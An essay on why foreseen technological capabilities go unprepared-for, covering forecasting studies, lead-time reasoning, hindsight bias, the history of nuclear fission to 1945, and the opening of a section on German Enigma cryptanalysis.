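# Why scientists who foresee a capability on paper still fail to prepare for it

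## Foreseeing a capability, and being ready for it

A capability is foreseen when someone argues, in a publication or other document, that it is possible before anyone has achieved it. Examples include the atomic bomb, the forging of digital signatures, a bird flu that spreads between mammals, and the birth of gene-edited children. In each case, someone set out the idea years before the demonstration (the first time a capability works in practice), yet most of the people and institutions with something to lose were unprepared. The pattern matters again now because AI companies and governments are writing rules for abilities that no AI system has yet shown.

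Preparation for quantum computers that could break encryption has been slow and is still unfinished. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a proof that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could quickly solve the two mathematical problems on which most public-key encryption relies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its first standards for replacement algorithms thirty years later, in 2024. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin and Ethereum had plans to switch to the new algorithms as of June 2026 but had not yet done so. Nobody has built a large enough quantum computer, so the delay has not yet cost anyone their savings.

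### What a prediction can supply

Scientists who "knew it was coming" may have known very different things, which partly explains why they failed to prepare. A prediction can cover whether a capability is possible, how someone could reach it, what that would cost, and when it will happen, but few predictions cover all four.

Shor proved that a quantum computer could break widely used encryption, and gave an explicit algorithm for doing it. His proof didn't show how hard such a computer would be to build. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026), a paper on replacing the encryption at a financial institution, still estimates that a machine able to break current codes is ten to thirty years away, and calls even that range very uncertain.

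The novelist H. G. Wells got less far. His *The World Set Free* (1914), published eighteen years before the neutron was discovered, describes a war fought with atomic weapons. Wells correctly predicted that such weapons could exist, but not how they would work. As AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) points out, his bombs are small and burn indefinitely, leaving old battlefields uninhabitable. A general who took the novel seriously in 1914 could not have ordered equipment or hired experts to prepare for such a war.

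The mathematician John von Neumann misjudged cost. In *Can we survive technology*, an essay on the coming quarter-century, von Neumann (1955) expected nuclear power to become far cheaper and industry to move, in the long run, from splitting atoms to more abundant sources of nuclear energy. According to an online summary, *Can we survive technology by von Neumann*, he thought nuclear fusion and the transmutation of elements were much more practical than they have turned out to be. Physicists already knew that fusion releases energy, since the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but controlling it at a bearable price was a separate problem.

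Some evidence suggests that dates are harder still. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior US Army scientists how many had come true. A forecast counted as true if the technology existed in any technologically developed country as a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

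The same paper reports a much worse result from Fye and colleagues (2013), who studied forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of that year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and forecasts of eleven years or more only 14 percent.

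The two studies covered different forecasts, which may explain some of the gap. They also measured different things. A forecast that something "will exist by 2020" is correct if it appeared at any time before then. Kott and Perconti dropped the original authors' hedges, which made the claims easier to score, and left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which are close to the capabilities that matter most here. The safest conclusion is that forecasters can be fairly good at predicting what will exist but poor at predicting when.

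### Building, defending, governing

"Ready", like "foreseen", is a loose word. It can mean that someone has the knowledge, people and materials to build the capability, that those at risk can defend against it, or that rules for its use exist and somebody can enforce them.

People can easily foresee a capability without being ready for it. Von Neumann feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the defenders had time to devise a countermeasure. Governments have occasionally made rules for a capability before there was anything to build. In July 1972 the United States renounced the hostile use of climate modification techniques, "even if their development were proved to be feasible in the future", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Vietnam to bring rain, but changing a climate as an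 act of war was, and remains, hypothetical. A treaty against the military use of environmental modification followed. It entered into force in October 1978 and has 78 states parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page on the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

From here on, "readiness" without a qualifier means having both defence and governance in place when the capability arrives. This requires countermeasures, rules and a body able to apply them. A state that can build a bomb but has no means of dealing with its neighbour's bomb is not ready in this sense.

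A responsible body is a person or institution with both the duty to act on a prediction and the power to do so. People who make predictions seldom have that power. Shor, for example, could not order a bank to change its software after he proved his theorem.

### Lead time and preparation time

Lead time is the time between a credible prediction of a capability and its demonstration or first harmful use. Preparation time is the time needed to put the countermeasures in place once someone decides to do so. Between the prediction and that decision there is usually a delay. If *L* is the lead time, *P* the preparation time and *D* the delay, preparation succeeds only if

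*D* + *P* ≤ *L*.

Suppose that in 2000 an engineer publishes a sound argument that a cheap radio device, which nobody has yet made, could open the electronic locks on hospital medicine cabinets. Replacing every lock in the country would take seven years. A thief first uses such a device in 2012, so the lead time is twelve years and the hospitals have until 2005 to decide. If they decide in 2004, they finish in 2011, a year before the first theft, but if they wait until 2009, after a laboratory has shown a partly working prototype, they finish in 2016. For four years, anyone with the device can open the cabinets that still have old locks.

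Nobody in 2000 knows that the device is twelve years away. Suppose the best estimate is a one-in-ten chance that it appears by 2007 and a one-in-two chance that it appears by 2012. Hospitals that begin at once will finish in 2007 and run a one-in-ten risk of being late. Hospitals that wait until 2005 for better information will finish in 2012 and run a one-in-two risk. So not knowing the date is a poor reason to wait, unless new locks are very expensive compared with stolen drugs. The expense matters because the device may never appear, and the hospitals would then have replaced every lock for nothing.

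One compromise is to agree in advance on a trigger, an event or measurement that starts a planned response. The 2009 prototype would have been too late a trigger, even if everyone had followed the plan, because the response takes seven years and the first theft came three years after the prototype. It would have worked if the hospitals had designed the new lock and ordered the parts before the prototype appeared, leaving only three years of work.

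Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before a large quantum computer exists. They must do so even sooner where information has to stay secret for a long time, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once the machine arrives. If the messages must stay secret for ten years and replacing the old algorithm in every system that uses it takes five, the work has to start fifteen years before the machine arrives.

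*Quantum Horizon* compared how long Bitcoin and Ethereum would take to migrate with when a quantum computer might arrive. A migration that starts in 2026 would end between about 2029 and 2031, before a quantum computer arrives in 2035, which the paper treats as early. Of the combinations it modeled, only a start in about 2033 with an early quantum computer failed to finish in time, though testing more closely spaced dates would have shown that other late starts also fail. The paper concludes that the constraint on both networks is governance, meaning how soon they can agree to begin.

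Other preparations take much longer. Kott and Perconti estimate that a major US defence programme takes around two decades to go from concept to first operational use, and that the science behind it takes another ten years or more. Planning that far ahead requires long-range forecasts, and Fye and colleagues found that the dates given in such forecasts are right about one time in seven.

### Why the record misleads

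Historical cases are a biased sample for studying who prepared. When a capability arrives, people write books about it and look back for those who foresaw it. A capability that never arrives leaves much less of a record. In 1998 a group led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported triggering the release of energy stored in an excited form of the hafnium nucleus, at about 100,000 times the energy of a typical chemical reaction per event. Talk of a hafnium weapon followed. No other group has reproduced the result, and few people outside physics and arms control remember it. Anyone who studies only the warnings that came true will overestimate how reliable warnings are and judge the people who ignored them too harshly.

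The filter can also hide successes. When people set up rules or defences early and nothing bad happened, as with the treaty on environmental warfare, it is hard to tell whether the preparation worked or the danger was never there.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, makes a related complaint about writing on AI risk. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both argue that experts are bad at ruling technologies out, and both rely on the same few stories about nuclear physics and the Wright brothers. Aird suspects that they chose the stories because the stories fit their argument. If so, the stories are weak evidence of how often experts err, since someone looking for four striking mistakes could find them whether experts were right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent. The mistakes can also look less serious on inspection. In 1939 the physicist Enrico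 Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", but by that he meant ten percent. A commenter on the essay replied, reasonably, that an expert who says "remote" and means ten percent misleads listeners about as badly as one who is wrong.

A second distortion comes from the reader. People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic experiments, from 1975, are reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added last sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened, which was false for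 three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

English-speaking students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 percent. Students who had read, falsely, that the Gurkhas won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported ending also changed which facts students considered important. Those who had read of a British victory gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses than those who had read of a Gurkha victory.

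Asking people to correct for this did little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others who had not been told the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it higher odds than they had.

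The size of hindsight bias is unsettled. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17 on a scale that runs to 1. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in the replication database FORRT, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants, but two later attempts failed. In one of these, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. Pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12.

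So we shouldn't attribute every harsh judgment of the past to hindsight. But the version of the experiment most relevant here has been replicated. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff showed that people who know the result of a scientific experiment find it more predictable than people who know only the design. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues repeated that finding with 608 participants, with an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

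Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might have one. For a historical case, that means using the papers, letters and minutes of the day to work out what a competent reader could have concluded then, and which of the four parts of the prediction were available, and to whom. Correcting for the filter on cases means looking for the ones it removes, which are predictions that failed and people who acted early, such as the biologists who paused their own experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Both precautions are needed from the first case on, because anyone who knows about Hiroshima can easily read a plan for the atomic bomb into Leo Szilard's secret 1934 patent, even though Szilard identified no material in it in which his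 chain reaction would run.

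## Nuclear fission: from Szilard's idea to a government programme, 1933 to 1945

Physicists had known since about 1900 that atoms store far more energy than any fuel. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy suggested that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might lack only a detonator (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). By the early 1930s experimenters could break up light nuclei by firing particles at them, but almost every particle missed, and the few hits released much less energy than the machines used. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was talking "moonshine".

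A chain reaction would make up for the misses, because the target would supply new particles. It needs a nucleus that breaks when struck by a neutron, a particle without electric charge, and releases more neutrons as it does. Some of these neutrons escape or end up in other atoms without breaking them, and the rest break more nuclei. If each break causes on average *k* others, one break leads to *k*ⁿ breaks in the *n*th round. When *k* is less than 1 the reaction dies out, and when it is exactly 1 the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. When *k* is 2, the number of breaks in a round passes 10²⁰, a hundred billion billion, in the 67th round. In 1933 nobody knew of a material that would behave like this.

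### The patent of 1934

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Berlin for London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. He later said that he thought of the chain reaction while crossing a street. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 and completed the application in April 1935. The Patent Office kept it secret at his request and published it only in 1949.

Szilard was right that neutrons could carry a chain reaction, since the positively charged nucleus does not repel them, but most of his details were wrong. In one scheme, a carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron, which a beryllium nucleus absorbs before emitting another bound pair. Such pairs are not stable, and even if they were, the number of particles would never grow. In another scheme, beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two ordinary ones. That would multiply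 the neutrons, but each reaction absorbs about 1.7 million electron volts of energy. An earlier draft mentioned uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilard removed the passage, and he had not expected either element to split.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard's patent amounts to a conditional statement that if some reaction takes in one neutron and gives out more than one, a chain reaction is possible. The reasoning was sound, but no experiment in 1934 suggested that such a reaction existed. Wellerstein therefore thinks that contemporaries who considered Szilard something of a crank were perhaps right, given what they knew. British physicists also had a less creditable reason to distrust him. According to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, they suspected that he was after money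 because he patented his ideas.

Szilard himself nearly gave up. In the last days of 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent it held for him, because indium, the latest element he had tried, had failed. A month later he cabled the Admiralty to ignore the letter. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts, and named the process fission. The most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts per event.

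The experts in Rome are easier to fault than those in London. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium in 1934 but mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken up, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. Physicists expected a nucleus to lose a small piece at a time, and for four years they interpreted their results that way.

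The patent changed very little. Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted military officials to examine the idea and pay for research. *New report*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises a longer study that Grace wrote for it, leaves open whether he wanted attention or secrecy, and concludes that he got neither. The patent did stay secret, but other physicists had the idea without it. Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in the Soviet Union in 1934, and after the news of fission Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility within about a week of each other. Szilard did gain five years of thinking about the problem, so he knew at once which measurement mattered.

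A credible prediction dates from early 1939 at the earliest, which gives a lead time of about six and a half years before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Szilard's patent came eleven years before the test, but its prediction depended on a reaction that was still unknown. It gave governments nothing to prepare for, and it looks firmer in hindsight than it was.

### Two ideas of caution

By January 1939 both Szilard and Fermi were in New York, Fermi as a refugee from Italy's race laws. Szilard wanted physicists not to publish fission research, so that Germany would not learn from it. Fermi, who put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten percent, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.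 Ord points out that both uses of the word are ordinary, since a scientist is conservative in avoiding startling claims and someone responsible for safety is conservative in assuming that the danger may be worse than it looks.

Even a ten percent chance that Szilard was right was enough to justify delaying publication, because publishing might show Germany how to begin work on a bomb, while an unnecessary delay would only make some papers appear late. Physicists of the time would have weighed the harm of delay differently. Many believed that science would go wrong without open criticism, and Fermi regarded publication as part of scientific morality.

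Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February. He explained that neutrons from fission might make bombs possible, and that a cable would follow if the New York physicists agreed on any restriction. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed the plan had lapsed, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

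The Columbia University group had just found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued with Fermi about whether to publish. Fermi accepted that he was in the minority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French result appeared, he thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, and *k* depended on that number. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who was slow to make it.

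Meanwhile Szilard's friends worked out a plan. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would show who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help, and so did Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, though he doubted the plan would work. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Halban to ask whether the French would join.

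They refused. Weart pieces together their reasons from letters and later interviews:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The French doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, since as far as they knew only two Central European refugees were behind it. Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them.
- If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
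- Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

The French also thought the secret was leaking from the American side, because an American news agency had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had already made the French discovery. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie result concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot-Curie replied that they should publish.

In its next paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, his group estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate was high enough to convince many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Within days, the physicist George Thomson alerted the British government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office in Berlin. According to Badash and colleagues, Germany was the only great power with a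 military office devoted solely to fission when war broke out.

Another laboratory would probably have measured the number before long, but a delay of five months would have kept it secret until after the war began in September, when scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The scheme failed because it needed everyone's consent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one most optimistic about the results decides for all of them. In New York three people had discussed the question and Fermi had accepted the majority view, but their decision did not bind the scientists in Paris.

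A more limited effort to withhold results did succeed in 1940. Szilard held back a paper of his own on reactors. Fermi had a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. He lost his temper at the suggestion that he withhold it, but Pegram persuaded him not to publish. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the same American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

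That June the *Physical Review* printed a paper on a new element made from uranium, which physicists as far away as Britain thought much too revealing. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. They agreed, and within weeks he and his colleagues controlled what American journals published on the subject. The government took no part. Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked the year before, because he held a recognised position and the German army was overrunning France. But Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals and guessed why.

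### From tons to pounds

Most governments soon accepted that a bomb was possible in principle, but they wanted to know whether anyone could build one during the war. That depended on the amount of material needed and the cost of preparing each pound of it, both of which were extremely uncertain. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a member of the Paris circle, published an estimate of 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons under more favourable conditions. A weapon of that size would have to travel by ship. In August, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port but could well be too heavy for an aircraft.

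Bohr had meanwhile argued that only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, splits easily. Separating it from the rest looked hopeless. In April 1939 he told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, concluded that a bomb was impossible, and by the autumn Britain was close to dropping uranium research.

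Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, estimated how much of the rare form a bomb would need if it could be separated. Their figure of "a pound or two" was too low. It was less than a ten-thousandth of Perrin's, and although the material was far rarer, a factory might conceivably produce that much. They wrote a secret memorandum, and the British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study the question.

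Peierls's change of course shows how much the estimate mattered. In June 1939 he had worked out a formula for the critical size, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He hesitated to publish it, but did so once he was convinced that ordinary uranium would not work for a bomb and that nobody was likely to separate the rare form in quantity. Less than a year later, he wrote to the government in secret, using much the same physics but a different estimate.

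In its July 1941 report, the MAUD committee predicted the force of an atomic explosion to within a factor of about four. But it badly underestimated the cost, as did Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research.

| Estimate | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD, 1941: plant for ten bombs a year | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| MAUD, 1941: running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |
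| Bush, late 1942: the whole project | $400 million | about $2 billion |

The first two rows rest on Ord's calculations and the third on Wellerstein's account. The committee underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had foreseen the final bill. Accuracy did not decide what governments did in either case, since Perrin's overestimate discouraged work and the committee's underestimate encouraged it.

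Bush was much better on timing. He expected bomb production to begin at the end of 1944 or the start of 1945, and the first bomb was ready in July 1945. Wellerstein attributes this partly to coincidence, since the work did not go as Bush had planned. The project's managers could also use their huge budget to help meet a target date, by pursuing several routes at once so that a delay on one need not delay the whole project.

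Germany is a useful comparison because it had the idea, the early start and the army office. Its physicists never gave the government an analysis like that of Frisch and Peierls, and nobody in authority asked them for one. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, they showed that an experimental reactor could produce more neutrons than it consumed, but according to Ord they did not use the result to argue for a much larger programme. Other things also held them back, including the loss of the many scientists the Nazis had driven out, so the missing analysis can't be the whole explanation.

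### The American delay

Einstein and Szilard asked Roosevelt for very little, suggesting in their letter that he appoint someone to keep officials informed and help find private money for research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered the letter in October 1939. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, and early in 1940 the military provided $6,000.

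The committee was supposed to look into the subject but showed little urgency. When Szilard pressed for secrecy in April 1940, he got only a suggestion that the scientists might censor themselves. By 1941, Wellerstein says, American officials had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

Britain's MAUD committee, by contrast, concluded that a bomb was feasible. Britain sent the findings to the United States and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew there to find out why. Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to his committee's scientists. Oliphant bypassed him and explained the results to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, and the two of them made the case in Washington. Bush became convinced and took control of fission research himself.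 Soviet intelligence had a summary of the British report by September 1941, so Moscow may have learned of it slightly before the American scientists did.

Judging by its spending, the United States government committed itself to building the bomb in September 1942. It had spent about $15 million on the work since 1939. That month it gave the project top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves, and over the next three years it spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much. At its peak in 1944 the project took up 0.4 percent of national income and employed about 125,000 people.

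Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's letter, where popular histories often begin the American project, made much difference to the date of the bomb. He reasons that Briggs's committee existed only to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible, and that some other agency would probably have set up something similar. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. Ord gives Szilard more credit for bringing the government in, though he too describes the commitment that followed as quite limited. He also thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves contradicted himself on this, calling the help useful but not vital and also saying that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

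So three of the six and a half years passed with very little done, even though a committee was in place and the president had shown interest. Briggs was formally responsible, but he lacked the conviction to act on what he received and did not usually pass it on.

### Preparing to govern the weapon

Once the government committed, it prepared far more thoroughly to build the weapon than to control it. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists to keep out of it. Ord considers this a serious mistake, because the politicians spent little time on the subject and much of the best thinking came from the laboratories.

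Bohr tried to change the policy in 1944. He expected other countries to build bombs, and feared that the Soviet Union would see a surprise use of the bomb as a threat. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell Moscow about the project before they used the weapon, as a first step towards international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Winston Churchill, whom Bohr met in London, angrily rejected the idea. In September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, dismissing the proposal. They also agreed to put Bohr under surveillance (Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*).

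Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr approach leading scientists in other countries themselves. Bohr refused because he thought they should respect wartime security.

Szilard was no more successful. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum warning that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities and set them off later, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002). Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but the president died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard instead met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

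In June the Franck Report, written by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The scientists wrote that with such an attack the United States would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and make a later agreement harder to reach. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first and treating its use as a question of long-range policy.

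The report is dated 11 June, ten days after the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear matters, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note that, in Byers's reading, seemed designed to weaken its effect. The committee's four scientific advisers, who included Compton, Fermi and Oppenheimer, replied within days that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman to give Japan full terms and a chance to surrender first. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and Truman never received it.

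The Franck group correctly foresaw the arms race, but that doesn't show that its plan would have prevented it. The Soviet Union already had the main secrets through espionage, so telling Moscow would have given away little, but Stalin also had less to gain from an agreement. Langosco quotes a study of the 1945 and 1946 negotiations which concluded that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control, and that only radically different circumstances could have.

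### Advice that governments wanted

Langosco reviews an analysis of these episodes by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who conclude that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it. Bohr had fame, expertise and access to two heads of government, but he was put under surveillance. Szilard had worked on the project from the start without gaining any standing in the government. Langosco finds their conclusion too strong as a general rule, but accepts the weaker claim that people who want influence must understand the institutions they deal with.

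The history supports the weaker claim. Frisch and Peierls were refugees with no official power, yet their memorandum started the British programme. Oliphant helped to redirect American policy without any authority in Washington. Bush had more power than any other scientist in the country, but he also failed to secure international control. He and James Conant, the president of Harvard, made their own proposal in a memorandum, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates to September 1944, the month of the Hyde Park meeting. Bush also pressed the secretary of war hard for an agreement, and in September 1945 he warned Truman of a secret arms race.

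Whether governments listened to scientists depended on what the scientists asked for as well as their position. Wartime governments listened to outsiders who offered them a weapon, but rejected requests from insiders to give up an advantage. A reader of Langosco's review made the similar point that scientists have tended to succeed when their conclusions suited the people in power.

Ord judges that the atomic scientists had foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall. He doubts it mainly because their technical work, through Soviet spying, helped to speed up the arms race they feared. A further reason for doubt is that German leaders decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. The large American spending began that September, so nearly all of the $1.8 billion went into a race that the main rival had already left. Without the fear of Germany, a peacetime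 Congress might have refused the money, and the bomb might have arrived years later in a less hostile world. That is speculation, but Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

He could not have known it in 1939. Germany had discovered fission, had organised military research on it first, and had taken over the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race in those circumstances. It is harder to defend how little the Allies spied on the German programme until after the Normandy landings in 1944, although they sabotaged its heavy-water supply several times.

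By then officials had reasons to continue the project that didn't depend on Germany. In March 1945 Groves discussed Germany's coming defeat with the undersecretary of war. According to Groves's record, they agreed that it would end the race but not the need to go ahead, and he added that backing away now would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and resigned from Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists built the bomb. He was a notable exception among the scientists there.

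## Enigma: German cryptographers who found weaknesses in their own cipher

During the Second World War, the Allies read a large share of Germany's secret radio messages. The German armed forces enciphered these with Enigma, a portable machine that the engineer Arthur Scherbius invented in 1918. Polish mathematicians broke the army's version in 1932 and passed their methods to France and Britain in July 1939. The historian R. A. Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that in March 1944 the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park worked on more than 100,000 Enigma messages, not counting the navy's, and solved the keys for over half of them.

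The demonstration came before the war, but the Germans didn't know about it. Their cryptographers had to work out for themselves how an enemy could attack Enigma, and several came close.

### The machine and its settings

When an operator pressed a key, a lamp lit up under a different letter, which the operator wrote down as the cipher letter. The current ran from the key through a plugboard, three rotors and a reflector, then back through the rotors and the plugboard to the lamp. Each rotor was a disc with internal wiring that scrambled the 26 letters in a fixed way. The right-hand rotor turned one step at every key press and occasionally moved its neighbour, so the same letter typed twice usually lit different lamps. The reflector let the receiver decipher a message using the sender's settings, and it also meant that no letter could be enciphered as itself.

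Each plugboard cable swapped two letters. Operators normally used ten cables, which left six letters unswapped. A printed key list gave every operator in a network the day's rotors, their order, the ring setting for each rotor, and the pairs of letters to connect. The operator also chose the rotors' starting position for each message.

From December 1938 the army chose its three rotors from a set of five, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. Three rotors with 26 positions each have 17,576 possible starting positions. Ten cables can pair up twenty of the 26 letters in 26!/(6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ways, or 150,738,274,937,250. Leaving out the rings, which add little real protection, the number of settings is

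60 × 17,576 × (1.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰.

A bank of machines testing 120 settings a second would need about 42 billion years to try them all.

Numbers like these were part of Enigma's appeal from the start. Scherbius's firm advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. Ratcliff's *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003) argues that such numbers convinced the Germans the machine was safe. Walter Fricke, an astronomer who became one of the army's cryptographers, said after the war that his colleagues had not thought a better reflector important because "the plugboard was the real safeguard". The plugboard does account for nearly all of the 10²⁰.

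### What a guessed word does to the count

A codebreaker does not have to try every plugboard setting. He or she might guess that a message contains the German for "weather report". Since Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, the codebreaker can slide the guess along the message and discard every position where a letter in the guess lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext. Bletchley Park called such a guess a crib.

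Now assume some rotor setting. The combined effect of the rotors and reflector on the first letter of the crib, *S*₁, is then known, and so are *S*₂, *S*₃ and so on for the letters after it. Call the unknown plugboard swap *P*. A plaintext letter *p* passes through *P*, then *S*, then *P* again, and comes out as the cipher letter *c* = *P*(*S*(*P*(*p*))). Applying *P* twice restores the original letter, so

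*P*(*c*) = *S*(*P*(*p*)).

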